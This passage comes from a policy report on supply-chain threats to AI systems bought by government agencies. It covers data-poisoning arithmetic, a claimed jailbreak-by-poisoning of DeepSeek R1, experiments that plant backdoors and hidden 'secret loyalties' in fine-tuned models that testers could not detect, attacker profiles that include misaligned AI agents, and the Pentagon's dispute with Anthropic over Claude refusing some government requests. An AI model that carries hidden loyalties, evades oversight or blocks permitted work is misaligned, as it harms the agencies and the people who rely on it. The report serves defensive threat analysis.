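| Documents average 1,680 tokens | 250,000 | 420 million | 0.00042% |
| The filter catches 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
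| The training text is 10 trillion tokens | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.0029% |
| The attacker's documents all pass the filter | 250 | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| The model must read 0.1% poison, whatever its size | 87 billion | 100 trillion | 100% |

Souly and colleagues give the average length as 1,680 tokens, so the figure of 1,150 is too low, but correcting it changes little. An attacker has to publish the same 250,000 documents whatever the size of the training text, which affects only the percentage. The document count therefore gives a better sense of the work involved than the tiny percentage does.

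The last two rows matter far more. A filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents overall may recognise one kind of poison every time and another kind never, so an attacker who knows the filter, as in the hypothetical case, may need hardly any extra documents. The developer's filter may also remove less than 99.9%. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI judge failed to remove poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

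The bottom row suggests that the attack could be harder, because the calculation assumes that 250 documents remain enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues trained. If a large model instead had to read a fixed share of poisoned text, the attacker would need to plant as much text as the entire training set. Souly and colleagues' results are good evidence that a fixed share is not needed to make a model produce gibberish, but the evidence is much thinner for more complicated behaviour.

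Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that they also assume the filter never discards clean text. If it wrongly discarded 1%, the developer would lose a trillion tokens of good text, and the rejected text would contain roughly 3,500 clean tokens for every poisoned one. Anyone checking the rejected text by hand would see almost nothing but false alarms.

Graf and colleagues measured how often poisoned web comments survive the processing that turns web pages into training data, for one kind of poison and one openly documented set of filters. They examined 181,857 pages from a public web archive and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their test comments into saved copies. When software converted the pages to plain text, 71.9% of the comments survived, and 5.5% of those then got through the filters. Together, these rates imply that an attacker would succeed on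 about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

This is close to the one in a thousand that Banerjee and Aarne assume, but the match is partly a coincidence. Most of the loss occurs because most web pages have no comment section. The filters rejected whole pages for low quality or for not being in English, and did not check for poison. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 of them. But Graf's test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than Souly's documents, so 250 surviving comments might not be enough to plant anything.

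### The claim about DeepSeek R1

The evidence for Pliny the Liberator's poisoning of DeepSeek R1 comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post from 0DIN, which runs a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI models. Banerjee and Aarne present the poisoning as proof that such attacks already happen in the wild, but the evidence is weaker than that.

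Pliny keeps a public collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. In early 2025, R1 dropped its safeguards when a user asked it to research what Pliny said about "liberating" models and then liberate itself. This worked without a live internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had learned the trick from the collection during training. The timing fits a prediction, made by a participant in online discussions the previous July, that poisoned training data would take around six months to affect new models.

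The conclusion is plausible, but Figueroa and Pliny inferred it from the model's answers. They do not report finding the collection in R1's training data or running a control test, such as making the same request with an invented person's name. R1 might have learned about Pliny from ordinary articles and posts and answered in line with the request's premise. Or the request might work as a jailbreak even on a model whose training data did not contain the name.

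A similar incident from about the same time shows how easily people confuse the possible causes. Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics, and some observers called it data poisoning. Pliny credited the model's search tool, which had found text Pliny had posted online months earlier. Simonovich told The Stack that he would classify it as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a system reads while it is running. An agency can stop an attack that comes through a search tool by switching the tool off, but it needs a different model if the cause is in the weights.

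So far, the R1 case may be a crude instance of poisoning outside experiments. The experimental work, particularly Hu's, is a better reason to take backdoors seriously.

### Secret loyalties

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes secret loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and how freely the model chooses how to act on them. A backdoor is narrow in both respects, but the loyalties that worry researchers most are broad in at least one.

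Lamerton and Roger built the first experimental models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) on about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, a user with extreme views was considering violence or sabotage that would benefit a certain politician, and the model encouraged it. In others, the politician or the user's circumstances were different, and the model refused. The contrast taught the models to encourage such acts only when they would benefit that one politician.

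At all three sizes, the models encouraged the user in about 70% of new conversations of the right kind. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations with the wrong circumstances and at most 1% of those with the wrong politician. The 70% may be slightly high, because Lamerton and Roger used another AI model to judge the conversations, and all five mistakes they found when checking 50 by hand were false alarms. Testers who talked to the models without knowing which politician to ask about could not find the loyalty.

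Such a loyalty also takes more work to install than a backdoor. Under the same conditions, fewer than 1,000 examples were enough to install a fixed-trigger backdoor that worked almost every time. Lamerton and Roger tested whether clean data would dilute the loyalty by adding enough to reduce the poisoned share to between 12.5% and 3.1%. The loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of the relevant conversations, but the amount of poisoned data stayed roughly constant, so this does not show that a small amount is enough. An integrator or insider who controls the fine-tuning could supply thousands of consistent examples. An outsider posting on the web would find this much harder, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that web poisoning is precise enough to create a sophisticated loyalty.

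These models fall well short of a full secret loyalty. They favour their politician in one kind of conversation, which makes the loyalty resemble a backdoor with a vague trigger. They encourage users who are already considering violence, but do not look for opportunities, make plans or act on their own. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a full secret loyalty. People disagree about how large the remaining step is. One side of the discussion in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* holds that subtly favouring someone, or imitating a known character, is quite different from reasoning strategically on that person's behalf.

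The closest thing to a secret loyalty in a deployed product appears to have been an accident. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose because the model had information about who made it. A secret loyalty has to be deliberate, so on xAI's account Grok 4 did not have one. The episode still shows that a widely used model can favour one person's views without any notice to users.

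Broad secret loyalties therefore remain a forecast. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee sets three conditions for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe. Training has to produce the loyalty the attacker intended, the model has to hide it, and the model has to be capable and well placed enough to act on it. Banerjee thinks AI will meet the last condition once it can do AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then pass the loyalty on to its successors. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, which the research organisation Forethought labels a rough note, puts the threshold at a similar point, when AI matches human experts in AI research.

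Banerjee expects the risk to become serious within a few years, but to be easier to defend against than an AI that develops harmful goals by accident. Hiding the loyalty is the least certain condition, because developers can monitor a model's written reasoning and cut off private channels. Banerjee considers the first condition met or nearly met, partly because the loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's experiment did not affect other behaviour. But a loyalty is easier to contain when it covers only one kind of conversation. A model that had to recognise its principal's interests in budget tables, software and legal drafts would have many more chances to misjudge them or reveal its loyalty.

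## Ranking the threats, with a worked example

Even a modest AI system has a dozen components, each open to several kinds of attack, and no agency can check for all of them. Official frameworks help with parts of the ranking, but the rest depends on who might attack the system and what they could do with it.

### What the official frameworks cover

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, classifies attacks on AI by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Each attack has a number, so an agency and a vendor can be sure they mean the same one. The term "data poisoning" is quite vague on its own, since it covers several kinds of attack. In one kind, clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples but leaves their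 labels correct, so a reviewer who checks only the labels will miss it.

The catalogue mainly covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, so it mostly leaves out ordinary malware in software libraries. It does not rank the attacks. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out how an organisation should decide what to do about them, and they make no recommendations on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. A draft successor came out on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately.

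ATLAS, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes attacks as sequences of steps, from studying the target to doing the damage, and illustrates them with case studies. It follows the format of MITRE's well-known catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques, so an agency's security staff should find it familiar. It helps to trace how an intruder might get from a stolen password to a replaced model. But supply chain compromise is only one of many techniques in ATLAS, and a buyer still has to work out which of its suppliers the technique applies to.

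NIST's supply chain risk guide, SP 800-161, starts from the supplier instead. It covers who owns or influences the company, how much the agency's work depends on the product, and which controls to ask for. Its 2022 revision includes sample scenarios, such as one in which a foreign government controls a supplier. NIST wrote the guide for hardware and software before agencies were buying language models at any significant scale, so an official has to work out what "malicious code insertion" means for a file of model weights.

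The framework that authorising officials would find easiest to use does not exist yet. Agencies already secure their systems with controls, such as access restrictions and logging, from another NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST is preparing overlays, which are selections of those controls adapted to AI. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. A year later, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the concept paper and an annotated outline from January 2026.

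The outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. The other four planned overlays are for generative assistants, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST released a preliminary draft of a companion document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in December. It organizes its advice by the outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework.

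"Super intelligence" in the newer titles is a new name for artificial intelligence, not a more advanced technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the older term. NIST's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Older documents keep their wording, so searches for federal guidance need both terms.

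For an official who has a meeting with a vendor next week, the eight-nation guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners is the handiest of the lot. It describes ten risks and gives a "key question" for the vendor on each. Six of them bear directly on tampering. They ask how the vendor:

- ensures that nobody has tampered with the training data
- ensures that nobody has maliciously modified the model
- verifies that a saved model is not compromised
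- knows that the model is not hiding malware
- keeps software libraries from adding weaknesses
- avoids risk from other companies' poor security

A vendor could answer all six questions with a vague "we follow industry best practice". Officials will learn more by also asking for evidence, such as who computed the model's checksum, from which file, and when anyone last compared it with the file that is running. An integrator that fine-tuned someone else's model can probably answer the question about training data only for its own examples.

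The guidance links six of the ten risks to NIST's attack numbers. It leaves the buyer to set priorities through its own risk assessment.

### Who might attack

Banerjee and Aarne profile four kinds of attacker, but they write about the most advanced general-purpose models, which agencies do not always buy.

| Attacker | Motive | Access | What holds them back | Banerjee and Aarne's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
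| Nation states | Military advantage, intelligence, sabotage | Hacking, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers, tricking staff | Diplomatic costs and retaliation; reluctance to spend secret software flaws on minor targets | Most likely |
| Insiders | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | A legitimate job with access to training systems and data | Prosecution; the limits of one person's access and skills | Moderately likely |
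| Misaligned AI agents | Unintended goals that emerged in training | Work inside an AI company, including on the next model | Limited abilities; retraining or shutdown | Probably not yet capable, but may be soon |
| Terrorist groups | Political aims, survival, damage to military systems | Poisoning public data | Small budgets, limited skills, military retaliation or prosecution | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed |

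The rows overlap because a foreign intelligence service can recruit an engineer. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives among the insiders because they can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. They also note that, as far as they know, no court has tested whether US computer crime law covers an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model.

The likelihood judgements are educated guesses. For nation states, Banerjee and Aarne point to past operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, which at least show that governments will sabotage important technology. Their judgement about terrorist groups relies much more on motive.

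The US government has started to plan for misbehaving agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The definition excludes actions directed by an adversary, so an agency whose agent behaves strangely may not know at first whether it has a control incident or a compromised component.

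Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals out of the table because they expect tampering with a model to earn very little compared with ransomware, data theft or stealing the model's weights, and to require more skill than the reward justifies. They consider one profitable scheme, in which an attacker biases a model that financial firms use for trading advice, buys the favoured shares first and sells after the price rises. They think this scheme is too hard to time and too likely to attract regulators' attention.

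Known attacks seem at first to contradict this, but at least one was plainly about money. In that attack, which NCSC-NZ describes, someone compromised a published AI library in 2024 so that users who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. NCSC-NZ also cites 2025 research in which security checks on popular sharing sites missed malicious model files.

But these attackers used AI components to deliver ordinary malware, not to change how a model behaves. Delivering malware requires no knowledge of how models are trained, and it makes money in the usual ways. Banerjee and Aarne's argument therefore holds for the learned behaviour of leading models, which is what they were discussing. An agency would still be making a mistake if it copied their list, because its components also include libraries and model files, and criminals may well be the most likely attackers of those.

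Their argument is also weaker for learned behaviour when the model helps decide who gets money. A fraudster who could make a benefits system approve false claims could profit without moving a share price. The attack would not take much skill either, since a few dozen poisoned examples have been enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier. But fraudsters already have stolen identities and forged documents, and may see no need for anything cleverer. Criminals therefore belong on a benefits agency's list of threats, though it is unclear how many would bother to poison a model.

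### The claims-sorting assistant

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example buys a second product, ClaimSort, from Integrator A. All the details are invented. Integrator A fine-tuned the open-weight model B-Base 2 on 40,000 past claims, which Subcontractor C had labelled with the correct queues. Integrator A then compressed the model to run on cheaper computers, connected it to the agency's case files and hosted it in a government cloud.

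ClaimSort reads each new claim along with the claimant's file and sends it to one of three queues: fast payment, ordinary review or fraud investigation. It handles a million claims a year and sends 400,000 of them to fast payment. Clerks read only a random 2% of those claims before payment. The model can only choose a queue, but the software around it can connect to the internet because it downloads its own updates.

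The agency wants the right people to get their money on time, the case files to stay private and the service to keep running. It also needs to protect its logs, since without them it could not work out afterwards which claims a compromised model had handled.

The plausible attackers are fraud gangs, data thieves, a bribed or aggrieved worker at a supplier, and a foreign intelligence service that wants the files. The agency leaves out terrorist groups, which have more dramatic targets, and misaligned AI agents, because a model that can only pick one of three queues has few ways to scheme. It should write these reasons down. If a later version of ClaimSort can change payment records or write to claimants, the second reason will no longer hold.

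| Threat | At stake | Likely attacker | Consequence | Existing check | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor in B-Base 2 | Correct sorting | Foreign intelligence service, or an insider at Developer B | Missorted claims when the trigger appears | Comparison with Developer B's checksum | A poisoned original passes |
| Behaviour that appears only after compression | Correct sorting | Someone who controls the weights before compression | Missorted claims | Accuracy test on the uncompressed model | Nobody tests the version in use |
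| Bias against one group, planted in the fine-tuning examples | Fair treatment | Aggrieved or bribed worker at Subcontractor C | Honest claimants wait weeks for money while under investigation | Yearly comparison of results by age, sex and region | Groups that the agency does not record |
| Fraud backdoor, planted in the fine-tuning examples | Public money | Fraud gang with a helper at Subcontractor C | Claims containing a certain phrase go to fast payment | Accuracy test and the 2% sample | Neither is likely to reveal an unknown trigger |
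| Replaced weights | Every sorting decision | Anyone with a stolen support login from Integrator A | Any missorting the attacker has trained in | Checksum at installation | Nobody checks the running file again |
| Data-stealing code in a model file or library | Case files | Data thieves, or a foreign intelligence service | Claimants' private details leak | Malware scan at installation, network logs | Scans miss new hiding methods, and libraries update themselves |
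| Mining software in a library | Computing budget | Criminals | Higher bills and a slower service | Spending alerts | Theft too small to set off an alert |
| General loss of accuracy | Working service | Saboteur at a supplier | Clerks sort claims again by hand | Weekly accuracy figures | Small declines |

The compression threat involves quantisation, which stores each of a model's weights with fewer digits. Vassilev and colleagues cite work demonstrating that an attacker can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when compressed with a widely used method. Integrator A could therefore trigger the change itself while acting honestly. The agency can remove most of this risk by testing the compressed version.

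The 2% sample is a weaker check against fraud than it looks. If a gang puts 200 claims a year through the backdoor and a clerk reads each one with a probability of 2%, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

However, finding the claim does not reveal the attack. The clerks read 8,000 fast-payment claims a year, and if ClaimSort makes ordinary errors on 3% of them, the clerks will find about 240. Chance would move that total by around 15 from year to year. The gang adds about four, and each looks like another ordinary error unless somebody compares the errors and spots the phrase that the gang's claims share.

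### Ranking without frequencies

Risk managers usually multiply how often something happens by how much harm it does, but nobody knows how often AI components are compromised. A successful backdoor may never be detected, so the known cases are a poor sample of all cases. NCSC-NZ reports that hostile actors are already poisoning training data and that 2025 research found several victims, but it does not give a rate. Attackers also adapt, so even a good count from last year might not predict next year's attacks.

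The agency can still compare threats using information it can find out. It ranks them first by consequence, separates those with similar consequences by the access an attacker needs, and settles any remaining ties by the chance of noticing the attack.

Consequence comes first because it depends mostly on what the system can do, which the agency knows and controls. Officials can estimate the harm from leaked case files without knowing anything about hackers. Three bands are enough: severe harm that the agency cannot correct, serious harm that it can largely correct, and limited harm such as wasted time or computing power.

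The next criterion is the access an attacker needs, which is a rough proxy for likelihood because more people can publish a malicious library than can take over a developer's release. The three bands are outsiders, people with ordinary jobs at a supplier, and people in privileged positions, such as those with an administrator's login. The agency should judge each threat by the easiest route that has worked in a real attack or an experiment. An outsider could in theory use poisoned web text to give B-Base 2 a backdoor for benefit claims, but experiments so far have not produced anything close to that specific.

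The chance of noticing comes last because the agency can change it by adding checks. It overlaps with consequence, since an attack that runs for nine months does more harm than one caught in a day. Judging every consequence over the same period, say three months, mostly removes the overlap.

| Rank | Threat | Consequence | Access needed | Chance of noticing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Data-stealing code | Severe | Outsider | Fair |
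| 2 | Bias against one group | Severe | Ordinary job | Fair |
| 3 | Replaced weights | Severe | Privileged | Poor |
| 4 | Fraud backdoor | Serious | Ordinary job | Poor |
| 5= | Behaviour after compression | Serious | Privileged | Poor |
| 5= | Backdoor in B-Base 2 | Serious | Privileged | Poor |
| 7 | Mining software | Limited | Outsider | Good |
| 8 | General loss of accuracy | Limited | Ordinary job | Good |

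Bias ranks above fraud because the agency can recover some of the money it loses to fraud, but a late payment will not undo an eviction. Replaced weights rank high for the same reason, since an attacker could train the replacement to single out a group. A finance director might well put fraud higher. The table shows that this disagreement would be about the severity of the harm, not the odds of an attack.

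Mining software has the strongest record of real incidents but ranks second to last. If the agency finds a miner, it should treat the discovery as evidence about the top-ranked threat rather than as a billing problem, because whoever got the miner into the library could have used the same route to install code that copies case files.

The ranking also shows where a change in design would help more than better detection. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and building applications to limit what an attacker could do with their output. The same approach works for the software around the model. If the agency blocks all of ClaimSort's outgoing connections except to one approved update server, data-stealing code has almost nowhere to send the files. The code could still change sorting decisions, so the consequence drops only from severe to serious, but the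 threat falls from first place to third even if the agency never detects the code.

Spending need not follow the order in the table. The biased examples and the fraud backdoor would both come through Subcontractor C, so reviewing its work addresses both the second and fourth threats. Checking the running weights against the approved checksum addresses only the third, but it is quick and a computer can do it every night.

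### The trouble with red, amber and green

Many agencies would instead put these threats on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence with squares coloured red, amber or green. Officials like it because they can take it in at a glance.

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. The paper shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. A matrix can give the same colour to risks of very different sizes, or give the smaller of two risks the worse colour.

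To reproduce the last problem, suppose a matrix counts a likelihood below 10% as low and above 50% as high, and counts a loss of $1 million to $10 million as medium and anything above that as high. A threat with a 60% chance of costing $1.2 million has high likelihood and medium consequence, which many matrices colour red. A threat with a 9% chance of costing $90 million has low likelihood and high consequence, which they often colour amber. The red threat's expected loss is $0.72 million, while the amber threat's is $8.1 million, about eleven times as much.

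Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the likely risks tend to be mild and the unlikely ones severe. Suppose we score likelihood and consequence from 0 to 1, and the matrix rates a threat as medium if either score is at least 0.5 and low if both are below it. Suppose also that the two scores always add up to 0.75. A threat scoring 0.4 and 0.35 is low, and its risk (the product) is 0.14. A threat scoring 0.65 and 0.1 is medium, but its risk is 0.065. The product is largest when the two scores are close together, so under these assumptions every medium threat has a smaller risk than every low one, and an official would do better by choosing at random than by following the ratings.

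The more common threats to AI components may well be the less serious ones. Cryptocurrency-mining malware is fairly common and mild, while a hidden bias in who gets investigated is probably rare but would be grave.

A risk matrix is reasonable as a first sift. Its defenders usually argue that nobody has the probabilities a better calculation would need, and that a matrix gets busy people to discuss the risks, records what they thought, and separates the urgent from the trivial. Cox recommended caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating, not a ban. But these arguments don't justify using the colours to allocate money, which officials are likely to do because they can read the chart at a glance.

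The ranking for ClaimSort avoids multiplying invented probabilities, but it shares some of these weaknesses. Its bands are coarse, and two careful people could place the same threat in different ones. Because consequence always comes first, a threat just inside the severe band outranks every serious threat, however much easier the others are to carry out. It helps if two people rate the threats separately, discuss the differences, and check how the ranking changes when doubtful cases move to a neighbouring band. For instance, if fraud counted as severe, it would rise from fourth place to second. It would rank ahead of bias because both need only an ordinary job at a supplier and fraud is harder to notice.

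The programme manager may have to produce a matrix anyway, because the agency has to weigh these threats against its other risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, describes how the risk registers for individual systems should feed into a risk profile for the whole organisation. An amber square gives the people who compile that profile very little information. The entry for ClaimSort should also include the consequence, the access an attacker would need and the gap in the existing checks, so that a senior official can question the judgement behind the rating.

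## Deciding which suppliers to exclude

Governments' most common check is to refuse certain suppliers outright. This takes little work, because a contracting officer can compare an offer with a list of banned names without testing the product. But the officer still has to know what is inside the product. If the offer for ClaimSort names only Integrator A, the officer won't know to check whether Developer B is banned.

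### Bans that name the supplier

The AI bans follow a pattern that Congress set in 2018, in Section 889 of its annual defence act. That section stops agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and some surveillance equipment from three other Chinese companies. It also stops agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment, even for work unrelated to the government.

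Congress did something similar for AI in Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the text, which bans any AI from DeepSeek or its backer, the Chinese hedge fund High Flyer. The ban also covers AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. The Secretary of Defense had 30 days to order this AI removed from the department's systems and devices.

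Contractors had the same 30 days, but their duty is narrower than under Section 889. They may not use the banned AI to perform a Defense Department contract, though they may use it for other customers. A software contractor therefore has to know which model powers each coding assistant its programmers use on defence work.

For other developers, Section 1532 requires the Secretary only to consider a ban. This requirement covers companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies under the unmitigated control or influence of those countries, and companies on certain US government lists. Their AI is banned only if the Secretary decides that it poses a national security risk and issues guidance to exclude it. Two widely available summaries, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and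 WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, make the ban sound broader, so an official who relied on either might assume that the law already excludes every Chinese model.

The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, national security testing, military and intelligence operations, or "mission critical functions", and must then take whatever steps the Secretary considers necessary to reduce the risk. "Mission critical functions" could cover a great deal. The testing waiver is easier to defend, because the department can hardly study these models without running them.

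The law covers "successor" AI developed by the named companies, but it is unclear whether that includes a model that an American integrator fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights. The integrator could argue that it developed the resulting model. Hu and colleagues found that some backdoors survive further training, so a threat model should treat DeepSeek as one of the suppliers however the legal question is settled.

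Under a parallel provision, Section 6604, the Director of National Intelligence must write guidelines requiring the removal of DeepSeek from intelligence systems. Neither section binds a civilian benefits agency, which has to rely on other rules or on terms in its contract, such as those on foreign control in a General Services Administration (GSA) clause.

### Powers to exclude any supplier

Two other laws let officials exclude a supplier that Congress has not named. The older, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a time when Congress worried that the globalisation of the computer industry had left military networks open to attack. The newer, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets individual agencies exclude suppliers under 41 U.S.C. 4713.

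| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The 2018 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| What it covers | National security systems, and technology bought for them | Information technology generally, including cloud services |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as interference | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | The same kinds of act, plus extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
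| Warning to the supplier | The law does not require any | Notice and 30 days to respond, which an agency may delay if national security makes the matter urgent |
| Where the supplier can challenge it | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |

According to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), a supplier has 60 days from the notice to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act.

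Under both laws, officials must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder step could reasonably deal with the risk. Both laws concern the risk of tampering, so neither requires proof that the supplier has tampered with anything. The biggest difference is that one law refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person", which can more easily include an American company with no hostile intentions. In 2026 the Pentagon applied both laws to such a company.

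### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025, while discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

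On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. He formally made the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 on 3 March. He made a parallel determination under the 2018 act the same day, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

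Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts and has so far won one case and lost the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, setting aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the wider orders to agencies and contractors. The government conceded that no statute supported the order to contractors. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

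Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken the rules for making a designation. Hegseth's notices to Congress had to discuss less intrusive measures, but none did. Defence regulations required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the four-page assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. An agency that wants an exclusion to survive in court would do well to have different people assess the risk and negotiate with the supplier, and to record the alternatives it rejected.

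On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's finding of a national security risk. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. The majority disagreed with Lin about the motive, but both decisions can stand because they applied different statutes.

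On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote on 20 November. In the meantime, the Pentagon's exclusion stands, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban, so civilian agencies may still choose Claude.

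### Whether a dispute over terms is a supply chain risk

The Pentagon's argument starts from the risk that a model will refuse an order mid-operation. Michael's assessment described Anthropic's terms as an attempt to gain an "operational veto". The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. For a commander, the effect of such a failure is much the same whether it results from foreign sabotage or a supplier's principles.

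Thayer (2026) makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier taking on essential military work while reserving control over lawful uses, because the military then cannot be sure what it has bought.

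Anthropic argues that an open refusal is the opposite of sabotage. Lin read 10 U.S.C. 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and found no evidence that Anthropic had planned one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition for rehearing that the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Under that reading, a supplier that insists on a safety limit, or on a higher price for certain work, might risk exclusion.

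The evidence about access also favoured Anthropic in the California case. Michael had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California received unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems, and cannot see what staff type into it. Its limits on weapons and surveillance were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. One refusal the government cited came from the ordinary commercial model, which a health agency was using instead of the version for national security customers.

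The Pentagon then argued instead that Anthropic might poison future versions of Claude before delivery. This is an integrity threat, and the earlier experiments suggest that a developer could carry it out. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company. That distrust is hard to believe, because the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

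Lin was less convincing on whether the Pentagon could catch a poisoned update. The department and outside cloud providers test each new version before use, and the government offered no evidence that the tests would miss a planted vulnerability. That settles the legal question, but it doesn't show that the tests would work. Lamerton and Roger's testers failed to find a hidden loyalty when they didn't know what to look for.

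A threat model should list a supplier's known refusals separately from the risk of a secretly poisoned update. A known refusal limits what the product does, and the agency can test for it, plan around it or buy from someone else. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. A poisoned update is a threat from every supplier, because it takes only one recruited engineer or stolen password. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is perhaps weak evidence about motive, since ideology drives some insiders and a company known for objecting to military uses may employ people who feel strongly about them. But a more agreeable supplier could be compromised in the same way.

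The Pentagon argued more convincingly that its ordinary powers would not keep Anthropic's products out of systems that other companies built. Lin pointed to a rule that stops contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to debarred companies. But that rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, through which a good deal of AI reaches agencies. It also applies only after the government has debarred or suspended a company or started to do so, or after the company has agreed to stay out of government contracts.

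### Whether origin predicts compromise

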